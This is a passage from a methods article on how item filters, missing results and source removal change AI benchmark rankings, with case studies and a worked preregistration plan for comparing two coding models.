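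If two models lack the same m items, the leader on the remaining items is certain to lead on the full test only if it is ahead by more than m items. With Epoch AI's 16 exclusions, a lead of 17 tasks is enough. A smaller lead may well hold, but the evaluator has to argue that the omitted tasks would not have favoured the other model by enough to reverse it. Bounds also don't account for sampling error, so a lead that is certain to hold on the full test still needs a significance test before anyone treats it as a real difference in ability.

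Missing items matter more as scores rise. In September 2026, Vals AI's final standings on all 500 tasks had Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and the top seven models within two points, or ten tasks, of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, third with 96.2%, failed only 19 tasks, so an evaluator who left out 23 tasks could have removed all of those failures and reported a score of 100%.

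## How do rankings hold up when the filter is varied?

Rankings usually stay the same under a different filter when the gaps between models are large, and often change when the gaps are small. The main exceptions are filters that remove a whole source of items or don't count one model's missing results against it, which have reversed gaps of seven or eight points. An evaluator can check a ranking by scoring the models under every defensible filter, by finding the fewest items whose removal changes the leader, or by testing the lead on data that wasn't used to choose the filter.

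### Scoring the models under every filter

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed that psychologists prepare their data in every reasonable way instead of choosing one. Each combination of choices about what to exclude, transform or recode produces a different dataset, which can give a different result. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on every dataset and reports all the results. The paper used the effect of fertility on religiosity and political attitudes to show that analysing a single dataset could mislead. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, notes that data-preparation choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis.

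For a benchmark, the evaluator lists the defensible filters, scores the models under every combination and reports how often each model leads. Take the earlier 500-item example, in which only A solves 35 items and only B solves 25. Suppose the evaluator considers three rules for easy items, three for ambiguous items and two for crashed runs, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The first rule in each group drops nothing. The others drop these discordant items, with no item falling under two filters:

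| Rule | A-only items dropped | B-only items dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: drop items that every model in a separate panel solves | 6 | 2 |
| Easy: drop items that at least 90% of the panel solves | 10 | 3 |
| Ambiguous: drop items that both reviewers flag | 3 | 1 |
| Ambiguous: drop items that either reviewer flags | 7 | 2 |
| Crashes: drop the item for both models | 2 | 0 |

The next table gives A's lead in items under each combination. A negative number means that B leads.

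| Easy items dropped | Ambiguous items dropped | Crashes count as failures | Crashed items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 8 |
| None | Both reviewers flag | 8 | 6 |
| None | Either reviewer flags | 5 | 3 |
| Whole panel solves | None | 6 | 4 |
| Whole panel solves | Both reviewers flag | 4 | 2 |
| Whole panel solves | Either reviewer flags | 1 | −1 |
| 90% of panel solves | None | 3 | 1 |
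| 90% of panel solves | Both reviewers flag | 1 | −1 |
| 90% of panel solves | Either reviewer flags | −2 | −4 |

A leads in 14 of the 18 combinations and B in four. B leads only when the evaluator filters both easy and ambiguous items and uses the stricter rule for at least one of them, so an evaluator who tried the filters one at a time would have found the ranking stable. None of the 18 leads is statistically significant, which is another reason to call the two models tied.

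A's lead in 14 of the 18 versions does not mean there is a 78% probability that A is better, because the versions share most of their items and the count depends on which rules the evaluator listed. If the evaluator added two more cut-offs for easy items that dropped the same items as the 90% rule, A would lead in 20 of 30 versions, or 67%, without any new evidence about the models. The full grid is therefore more useful than the share, because readers can ignore the rows for any rule they find unreasonable.

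Multiverse analysis also works for choices other than filters. Parupudi compared 26 ways of asking the same questions, in effect applying the method to the test setup.

### The smallest removal that changes the leader

When two models answer the same right-or-wrong items, a filter must drop at least b − c + 1 items to put B ahead, whatever its rule. That minimum is enough only if A alone solved every dropped item. In the earlier example, the minimum is 11 items.

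Votes are more complicated. Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

where θ is a model's score. The scores are fitted together, so a vote between A and a third model also affects the gap between A and B, and some votes affect it far more than others. Trying every possible removal is impractical. A set of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, before anyone considers removing three or more.

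Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found a shortcut:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and start with the two closest models on either side of the place of interest, such as first and second.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, using a linear approximation instead of refitting the scores for each vote.
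3. Drop the votes that contribute most, up to a limit such as 1% of the total.
4. Refit the scores exactly on the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, move to the next closest pair.

The last step confirms every reversal the method reports, though the approximation can miss others. The check took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. The table shows the smallest removals that Huang and colleagues found to change first place, including those in two sports datasets they used for comparison.

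| Data | Votes or games dropped | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
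| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes moved one preview version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another preview version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such losses are very unlikely, so they lower the favourite's score more than losses to a close rival would.

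MT-bench was far more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because its 80 questions were carefully designed and experts judged the answers. But they also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer, and MT-bench compared only six models, with GPT-4 first and Claude-v1 second. A wider gap between those two could explain much of the difference in stability. The basketball data fit this explanation, because final scores don't depend on how careful a judge is, yet dropping 17 of almost 110,000 games was enough to change first place.

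#### Fragile does not mean likely to flip

The smallest removal is a worst case. It shows that a ranking depends on a few results, but not that a reasonable filter would remove those results. As the 500-item example showed, a small filter is very unlikely to be that lopsided by chance.

The two Chatbot Arena votes are a harder case, because a plausible filter might remove them. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to examine both votes, and it classified them as unlike what a typical user would prefer. A filter that dropped all such votes would probably remove these two, but it would also remove odd votes against the first-placed version and other votes that affect both scores, so the net effect could go either way. Determining the effect would require applying the filter to all 57,477 votes and fitting the scores again.

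Huang and colleagues also recommend that voting sites identify and remove uninformative prompts to make rankings less noisy. That could help, but it adds another filter, and the definition of "uninformative" could also change the order.

### Testing a lead after choosing the filter

An evaluator who uses the models' own results to choose a filter can't then apply an ordinary significance test to the same results. One remedy is to split the items at random. In the 500-item example, the evaluator could use A's and B's answers on 250 items to choose a rule, then apply it to the other 250 and test the lead only there. The evaluator must be able to apply the rule to the second half without looking at how A and B did on it. A cut-off based on what share of a separate panel solves each item would meet this requirement.

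Splitting the items in half increases the standard error of A's lead from 1.5 points to about 2.2, before the filter removes anything. An evaluator with few items may not be able to accept this loss of precision, which is one reason to choose the filter using other models' results instead.

Another approach keeps all the data but divides the permitted error rate between choosing the filter and ranking the models. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) applies it to 15 models' answers to MMLU, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The paper gives each model a range of possible ranks. The best is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

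They first calculated these ranges within each subject. If at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly be in the top three, they classed the subject as uninformative. This removed 27 subjects, including virology, and left 30. They split the total error rate of 5% into 1.5% for choosing the subjects and 3.5% for the final ranking.

This is better than ignoring the selection, but it seems a weaker safeguard than splitting the data, because the same answers are used both to choose the subjects and to rank the models on them. A subject on which one model got lucky looks more informative and is more likely to be kept, so the luck carries over into the final ranking.

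A subject that is uninformative alone can still affect the overall average. Suppose B leads A by one point in each of the 27 dropped subjects, too little to detect in any of them, and A leads B by 0.8 points in each of the other 30. B is slightly ahead on the average of all 57 subjects, but A is 0.8 points ahead after the filter. A valid test on the 30 subjects could confirm A's lead there, but it wouldn't show which model is better on MMLU as a whole.

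### Rankings that held

Rankings were stable in most of the published checks. SimpleQA Verified, for example, had the same leader as the original test. Two benchmark papers from 2026 report direct tests of their own filters.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models questions about language and literature, and experts graded the answers. Some answers were blank and scored zero. To check whether these zeros affected the results, the researchers recalculated the scores on the 187 of 222 questions that every model had answered. The first eight places stayed the same, and no score changed by more than 1.3 points. Lower down, DeepSeek V3 tied with a Qwen model, and the two lowest-scoring models, previously 0.2 points apart, also tied.

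This is good evidence that the blanks did not decide the top places. It is also unsurprising given the gaps, since Claude Fable 5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.9 points and Gemini led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.5. Changing the grader and the wording affected the top three more than dropping 35 questions did. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded answers to reworded questions, its grades placed it second and Gemini third.

Filtering reversed a ranking in the same paper. In the reworded run, the reasoning version of a small Mistral model failed to produce a readable answer to 757 of 2,131 prompts. With those failures counted as zero, it scored 19.3% and the standard version 27.9%. When Foster and colleagues excluded the failures, along with 23 questions on which the reasoning version had produced nothing readable, it led by 29.8% to 28.3%. The standard version's score barely changed, so the remaining questions were not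 much easier. The order changed because the filter removed the reasoning version's failures from its score, as in the earlier comparison of rules for missing results.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations, one with a deliberate flaw, and the model has to say which conversation is worse, where the flaw is and what kind it is. The published ranking leaves out the hardest 5% of items because a human check found that unclear and mislabelled items were concentrated there. Putting them back barely changed the order. The rank correlation between the two versions was at least 0.997, both overall and in each of three subject areas, and the top ten contained the same models. Based on the reported Kendall's tau, at most two of the 210 pairs of models changed places in any of these rankings.

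The filter was unlikely to change the rankings much, because it removed only 34 of 686 items and the models' scores spanned almost 1,200 points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. Changing the model that wrote the items had a much larger effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had generated the original conversations. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 generate a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 models kept almost the same order.

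#### ImageNet under different selection rules

An older experiment with image classifiers also found that ranks were stable while scores were not. ImageNet's builders had asked online workers whether each photograph matched its label, and kept photographs with a high selection frequency, the share of workers who said yes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built three test sets from newly collected photographs. One matched the selection frequencies of the original test, one required a frequency of at least 0.7, and one took the photographs with the highest frequencies. Accuracy differed by many points across the three sets, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order.

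Accuracy was also lower on the matched set than on the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), by Engstrom and colleagues, traced part of the drop to the matching itself rather than to classifiers' trouble with new photographs. A few workers' answers give only a rough estimate of how often a photograph would be selected, so photographs with the same measured selection frequency can have different true frequencies depending on their source.

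For example, suppose eight of ten workers approve a photograph. In one collection, 80% of photographs have a true approval frequency of 0.9 and the rest have 0.5. In another, 20% have 0.9 and the rest have 0.5. Photographs with eight approvals have an average true frequency of about 0.88 in the first collection and 0.71 in the second. Matching the measured frequencies would therefore make a test from the second collection harder than intended. This is regression to the mean, which also makes a filter model's first score too low.

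The correction changes what the lower scores mean, but not the finding about order, because all the classifiers were tested on the same photographs. The result is limited as evidence about today's filters. People's judgements determined which photographs stayed, so the filter was not directly connected to any classifier's mistakes. Phang and colleagues found much less stable rankings when a model did the filtering.

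### Rankings that changed when a source was removed

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines five collections of medical cases to test whether models can tell how urgently a person needs care. The researchers ranked 12 models on 527 clear cases, then repeated the ranking with each collection left out in turn. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last every time, but GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth without the 180 cases based on posts from a Reddit medical forum.

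The second column below gives approximate scores without the Reddit cases, worked out from the published scores for each collection.

| Model | All clear cases | Without Reddit cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 78.7% |
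| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 79.5% |

GPT-5-mini's score barely changed, but it fell five places because removing the Reddit cases raised the scores of the models just below it. Those cases had been unusually hard for these models. Some of the swaps were between models with similar scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 7.2 points behind GPT-5-mini to 1.7 points ahead.

A collection's size alone does not explain how much leaving it out changes the rankings. HealthBench supplied 250 of the 527 cases, but leaving it out moved no model by more than three places. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the rankings are broadly stable, although absolute scores and some middle places depend on the mix of cases. That conclusion is fair for the first and last places, but too reassuring for anyone choosing between GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

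In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that ranks 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth, even though MMLU-Pro looks like the safest of the six to drop. It and BBH, another of the six, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

A redundant benchmark can affect an average by giving extra weight to the ability it shares with another benchmark. Removing one of the two reduces that ability's share of the score from a third to a fifth, and models that are better at the other four tests move up. The overall ranking still changed very little. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, and Kendall's tau was 0.946, which means that fewer than 3% of pairs of models changed order.

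Dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Sha and Zhao also tested other weights, using 10,000 random sets in a kind of multiverse analysis. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. Nobody would defend many of those sets, but the leader still changed in 12% of trials when the weights were kept close to equal. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark, so it came first because of good results across the six tests, not the best result on each.

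AcuityBench and BenchScope removed whole sources rather than single items. Items from one source often suit the same models, so removing them together can take away many of one model's advantages. Like the whole-task results from Dehghani and colleagues, these two cases are a reason for caution about filters that remove most of a category, as SMART filtering did with high school politics in MMLU. They are weaker evidence about filters that drop a few scattered items.

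### Do large gaps hold and neighbours swap?

The evidence supports this pattern well for filters that remove scattered items for reasons unrelated to any of the models being compared. LALA's leading places, RankJudge's trimmed items and the ImageNet experiment all fit it. It also follows from the arithmetic, since reversing a larger lead requires a more lopsided removal of items.

The pattern is less reliable when the filter is related to particular models. Gemini 2.5 Flash made up 7.2 points when the filter removed a source on which it was weak, and the Mistral reasoning model made up 8.6 when its failures no longer counted. Evaluators should therefore consider both the size of the gap and how the removed items relate to the models.

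A high rank correlation doesn't show that the top models, which readers care about most, keep their order when the filter changes. Most pairs of models in a long ranking are far apart and would keep their order under almost any filter, which raises the correlation. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model changed even though the correlation looked excellent. The gap between the top two models and the number of discordant items behind it are better evidence about first place than the correlation between whole rankings.

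Whether two models are too close to rank depends partly on how large a gap matters to the reader. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as a separate observation, all 15 models had clearly different ranks. When they ignored gaps of less than two points, the possible ranks overlapped. If a two-point gap makes no practical difference, rankings that differ only in the order of two models within that gap do not conflict in practice.

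#### Why there is no base rate

These cases don't show how often a filter changes the leader, because they aren't a random sample. LALA and RankJudge checked their own rankings, while Huang and colleagues were looking for fragility. Developers whose ranking failed such a check might change the benchmark before publishing it, and a check that finds nothing surprising may never be published.

How often rankings change also depends on what counts as a change. Linzmayer and colleagues tried six changes to their benchmark, five that left out a source and one that reweighted the cases. All six changed the order of at least one pair of models, but none changed the leader. The rate is therefore 100% if any reordering counts and 0% if only a new leader does. It would also vary with how close the models' scores were, which differs greatly between benchmarks.

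Researchers could estimate how often filtering changes a ranking by applying one fixed list of filters to many benchmarks and reporting every result, grouped by the size of the original score gap between models. That would require a large collection of item-level results.

### Why these checks need item-level results

Overall scores are enough to calculate how many items separate two models that took the same test, but seeing how a different filter would change their scores requires knowing which of the dropped items each model solved. Splitting the items to test a lead also requires results for each item. Scores for each source make it possible to remove whole sources, as in the AcuityBench table, which may be one reason the clearest published reversals involve sources rather than single items.

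*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some benchmarks would support a much better study of filters than others.

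Total scores can hide a model's tendency to favour certain answers. The paper gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. One bAbI task is meant to test deduction with questions such as which animal Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models solved them, the groups largely followed the correct answer. Nearly all the items with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "sheep" into another. Some models apparently did well on an item because they tended to name the animal that happened to be correct. A filter that happened to remove mostly "wolf" items would penalise models that tend to answer "wolf", and nobody could see why from the totals.

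Evaluators can also use item-level results to see when a filter is dependable. Using 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and 122 models, the researchers left out one developer's models at a time and found that estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable. With a panel that broad, the choice of models should matter less than it did for Hu and colleagues, who used groups of six.

The main objection to publishing items is that they can end up in training data, after which a test measures memory. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or wait before publishing, and that developers can more easily exclude items they know about. These replies are reasonable but depend on developers choosing to exclude the items.

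The objection is weaker than it seems when the aim is to check a filter, because a table that gives each item an anonymous number and marks each result as right, wrong or missing reveals none of the questions. If the table also included each item's category and the reason for each exclusion, outsiders could rerun most of the filters discussed here. They would still need the questions to judge whether an item was really ambiguous, but a trusted reviewer could do that for a private test.

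The other objection is that publishing the models' responses takes extra work. The responses already exist when an evaluation ends, so evaluators have to convert, check and upload files but not run the models again. Maintaining a shared archive is more expensive and requires funding for many years. An evaluator who wants to let readers check one ranking does not need to wait for a shared archive, because a file of marks for two models on 500 items has only 1,000 entries.

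## What should an evaluator fix before seeing the results?

Before running either model, an evaluator should fix the list of items, the reasons for dropping any of them, the treatment of missing results and the main analysis. Recent guidance on AI evaluation recommends preregistration in general terms but contains little about dropping items. Evaluators therefore have to base their plan for the item set mostly on evidence about how filters affect rankings.

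### What existing guidance covers

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rule on item filtering. It reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and presents a long reporting checklist. One question is whether a preregistered plan set criteria for "selecting or excluding tasks in advance, rather than retrofitting explanations after results". Others cover how the evaluator counted refusals and malformed outputs, whether graders knew which model they were grading, and whether the evaluator dated and justified each departure from the plan.

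These questions help readers but don't limit what an evaluator may drop. Reuel and colleagues also built a public tool that displays evaluation records for 5,816 models, but they left out fields for commitments that evaluators make before a run. The tool includes only what evaluators are likely to publish, and preregistration systems are supposed to hold the rest. Someone reading a card can therefore see a score without learning whether the evaluator set the exclusion rules before the run.

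*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should state what would disprove their conclusions, and they get full credit only if they preregister their interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. The checklist includes the number of items in the test but not the number left out. A developer could therefore commit in advance to treating a score above 60% as dangerous, then decide afterwards which questions count towards the score.

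*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators preregister their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, develop filters and run pilot tests in the fourth, and clean the data after collecting all of it. They have to document changes and explain any departure from the plan in a final report. That would expose a filter that contradicts the plan, but an evaluator whose plan never mentioned filters would have little to explain. The registered plan therefore needs to include the filter rules.

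*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists preregistration as best practice. It defines this as writing and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before starting to set up the model. If evaluators find a fault during a run, the Network advises them to document it, consider rerunning the affected part and record what they did. Its debugging advice doesn't cover when evaluators may exclude a faulty item from the score.

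The Network also warns evaluators not to adjust prompts on the items that produce the final score. The same separation makes sense for filters, but it leaves far fewer items to score. The Network suggests keeping 20–30% of items for the final score as a starting point, which would reduce a 500-task comparison to 100 to 150 tasks. Evaluators can avoid that loss by using other models' results to choose the filter.

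Preregistration seems to be a recent addition to the Network's advice. An earlier list of agreed principles, in the UK AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, included stating the evaluation's objectives beforehand but not preregistration.

The July guidance builds on a draft about automated benchmark evaluations that NIST released in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's page inviting comments on the draft, outlines sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The page mentions neither preregistration nor item exclusion, but its outline is short and might omit topics that the draft covers.

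*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends that journals and conferences at least require authors to disclose whether they preregistered and, if they didn't, to justify that choice. It also suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tested. For filters, the equivalent question is how many different item sets the evaluator scored.

### The item list and its hash

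The plan should name the exact version of the benchmark and list every item, since several versions may be in use under similar names, as with HLE. For a coding benchmark, the plan should also specify which task descriptions, hidden tests and software environment will be used. A change to a test can alter a score even if the task's name stays the same.

An evaluator who can't publish these files can publish a cryptographic hash of them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the evaluator registers the hash in advance and later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. Reuel and colleagues mention hashes as a way to commit to a preregistration that isn't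 public.

A hash doesn't show when it was made, so an outside registry has to record the date. Hashing also doesn't stop an evaluator from registering several item lists and revealing only the one that gave the preferred result, unless the registry shows how many the evaluator filed. And if there are few possible lists, someone can work out the list from its hash. There are only 124,750 ways to drop two items from a set of 500, and a computer can hash all of those lists in seconds and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

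### Grounds for exclusion, and who applies them

The plan should contain a closed list of grounds for removing an item, each precise enough that two people would usually agree on whether it applies. A ground should be as specific as "the reference solution fails in at least one of five runs" rather than "the task is unfair". OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests two more grounds for coding tasks: the tests reject correct solutions over a detail missing from the description, or they check for work that the description never mentions.

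It also helps to rule out some reasons for excluding items. An evaluator shouldn't drop an item from the main score because it is hard, because both models fail it, or because a weaker model solves it and a stronger one doesn't. Dropping items of the last kind can remove evidence against the expected ranking.

Reviewers shouldn't know which model solved which items, because they may look harder for faults in the items that one model failed. Blinding is difficult with coding tasks, since a reviewer may discover that a test is too narrow only by reading a correct solution that it rejected. The evaluator can show reviewers both models' solutions in random order, without names or test results. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, so they should record a guess about which model wrote each solution. If they guess right about half the time, the blinding probably worked.

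### Filter models

The safest choice is to use no filter model for the main score. If the evaluator needs one to save money, the plan should give its exact version, its prompt, the number of attempts and the cut-off for calling an item easy. The filter model shouldn't be one of the two compared models or share a developer or base model with either, and the evaluator should run it before running them.

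Separating the models by company may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found similar errors in accurate models with no known link. The evaluator can check for a hidden link by running both compared models on a random sample of the dropped items. If the items only A solves far outnumber those only B solves, the filter has put A at a disadvantage.

### One item set and one rule for missing results

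An evaluator who removes an item from one model's score should remove it from every model's score. This matters most when the evaluator takes a competing model's score from its developer's announcement, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.1 showed. The plan should require item-level results for such scores, or require the evaluator to report bounds instead of naming a winner.

For missing results, the plan should state the time and step limits, because these affect how many runs end without an answer. It should also allow reruns only for faults in the evaluator's own equipment, such as a server outage, and apply this rule to both models. Rerunning crashed tasks for only one model gives it extra attempts.

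### The main analysis and the versions beside it

The plan should specify one main comparison on one item set, with its metric, number of runs and statistical test. It should also state whether the claim is about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, since only claims about generalized accuracy need a significance test.

An evaluator can calculate beforehand how large a gap the comparison is likely to detect. For two models near 75% on 500 tasks, Wang's rule of thumb implies a standard error of about 1.9 points. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5.4 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Putting that figure in the plan makes it harder to present a one-point lead as a real difference.

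The evaluator should also list any filtered versions in the plan, as a small multiverse analysis, and commit to reporting every one. They can still add a version after seeing the results but should label it as a later addition.

### A dated log of changes

Plans can change for good reasons, so the log should record each change, its date, the reason for it and whether the person who decided on it had seen any results. Carro and colleagues suggest a version-control system, which keeps every past version of a file. In Git, the most common one, users can set the dates themselves, so the evaluator should also deposit each version in a registry that adds its own timestamp.

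The table separates what existing guidance covers from what the evidence on filtering adds.

| Part of the plan | Existing guidance | Addition from the evidence on filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Item list | The Network: number each version of an evaluation | Fix the tests and answer keys as well |
| Grounds for exclusion | Reuel and colleagues: set criteria in advance | Use a closed list and rule out difficulty |
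| Judges | Reuel and colleagues: report whether graders were blind | Blind the people who decide on exclusions |
| Filter models | No specific rule | Name them and keep them unrelated to the compared models |
| One item set | The Network: make results comparable across models | Drop an item for all models or none |
| Missing results | Reuel and colleagues: report how refusals and malformed outputs count | Fix limits and reruns, and report bounds |
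| Main analysis | Carro and colleagues: specify the analysis before collecting data | Name the item set behind the headline score |
| Filtered versions | Reuel and colleagues: report sensitivity analyses | List the filters in advance and report all of them |
| Log of changes | Carro and colleagues: explain departures from the plan | Record who had seen the results |

### A plan for two coding models

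Suppose an independent evaluator wants to compare models A and B on 500 coding tasks with hidden tests. The plan could be as short as this:

1. The item set is version 2.1 of the benchmark, with all 500 tasks. The registry holds a hash of the descriptions, tests, reference solutions and software environment.
2. Before the models run, the evaluator runs each reference solution five times. A task that fails any of the five leaves the set for both models.
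3. After the models run, a task counts as faulty only if its tests reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. One confirmed fault triggers a check of every task.
4. Two programmers who work for neither developer judge each task separately, without seeing model names or test results. A third settles disagreements.
5. No filter model affects the main score. Five older models from other companies, which the plan names, identify easy tasks for a secondary table.
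6. Each model gets one attempt per task and 60 minutes. Timeouts, crashes, refusals and empty submissions count as failures. The evaluator reruns a task once if its own servers fail, whichever model was running.
7. The main result is the difference in the share of tasks solved, on the set left after step 2, with a 95% confidence interval and the mid-p version of McNemar's test. If step 3 removes tasks, the corrected result appears beside it. The evaluator names a winner only if both results favour the same model with p below 0.05.
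8. The evaluator also reports scores without the tasks that either programmer called faulty, and without the tasks that all five older models solve.
9. A public log gives the date and reason for every change, and states whether the person who made it had seen any results.

### Twelve broken tasks after the results

All 500 reference solutions pass, so every task stays in. Model A solves 372 tasks and model B solves 368. B's developer then examines the tasks that B failed and correctly reports that 12 have broken tests, which reject correct solutions. A had solved six of those 12, and neither model had solved the other six. Removing all 12 leaves A with 366 and B with 368, so B now leads by two.

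The evaluator shouldn't stop there, because nobody has examined as carefully the tasks that B passed. Under step 3, the report triggers a check of all 500 tasks. A colleague who won't be judging removes the names and results from the files and mixes in the 12 reported tasks without marking them. The programmers confirm that all 12 are faulty and find nine more: five that only B solved, three that both solved and one that neither solved.

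| Tasks scored | A | B | Only A and only B | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 372 (74.4%) | 368 (73.6%) | 50 and 46 | 0.68 |
| 488, without the 12 reported tasks | 366 (75.0%) | 368 (75.4%) | 44 and 46 | 0.83 |
| 479, without all 21 faulty tasks | 363 (75.8%) | 360 (75.2%) | 44 and 41 | 0.75 |

The evaluator reports the first and third rows together and names no winner, since neither lead is close to statistically significant. The second row doesn't belong in the results, because it depends on which tasks B's developer chose to read.

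The evaluator also publishes a list of the 21 removed tasks, with each task's fault, the programmers' verdicts, the date and each model's result. Readers can then put back any task they think was sound. Someone who puts back three of the five removed tasks that only B solved would find the models tied.

#### If checking all 500 costs too much

OpenAI's audit used at least six engineers for each task, and few evaluators could afford that for a whole benchmark. Evaluators who only want to know which model is ahead, and who will drop faulty tasks rather than repair them, can check only the 96 discordant tasks. This selection uses the results but treats both models alike, and here it would have found 11 faulty tasks and the same three-task lead for A. Checking only these tasks can't produce a corrected percentage for either model, because faulty tasks on which the models agree would stay in the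 score.

To get corrected percentages without a full check, the programmers could check 150 of the 500 tasks, chosen at random, and the evaluator could compare the models on the sound ones. The 12 reported tasks would count only if the random sample included them, since adding them deliberately would bring back the bias towards B. The standard error of the gap would be about 3.5 points, compared with 1.9 after a full check.

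The evaluator could also repair the tests without rerunning the models. The models never saw the hidden tests, so the evaluator can regrade their saved solutions with corrected ones. A corrected test might pass A's solution to a task that both models had failed, so the evaluator would have to check those tasks as well as the 96. The people who rewrite the tests should also work blind, because the wording of a new test can favour one model's solution. The plan above doesn't include repair, so the evaluator would have to record it in the log as a decision made after seeing the results.

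## Would preregistration work for AI benchmarks?

Preregistration would probably help most when an independent evaluator compares models that only their developers have tested. It would help less with scores that developers announce themselves, because a developer can run its model privately before registering anything. The evidence on preregistration comes mainly from psychology and medicine, where the findings are mixed, and from a few attempts in AI.

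### Psychology papers with and without a registered plan

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

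Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. The comparison can't separate the two effects, because a registered report both fixes the analysis and guarantees publication. The papers compared were also of different types. Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the comparison, reports that 42 of 68 registered reports were replications, while none of the ordinary papers were. Researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it, so one would expect more of the hypotheses in replications to fail.

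Preregistration without a promise to publish looks less effective. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same year, leaving out registered reports. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

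This doesn't prove that preregistration fails to prevent selective analysis. Researchers chose whether to preregister, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Van den Akker and colleagues also had to count results differently, using the registered hypotheses in the preregistered group and nearly everything in the results section in the other.

The second study is the closer comparison for benchmarks, because nobody guarantees to publish a ranking regardless of the result. The share of positive results has no direct equivalent in benchmarks, because a comparison of two models nearly always produces a leader. If preregistration worked for benchmarks, more evaluators would report that two models were too close to rank.

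### Heart trials before and after registration

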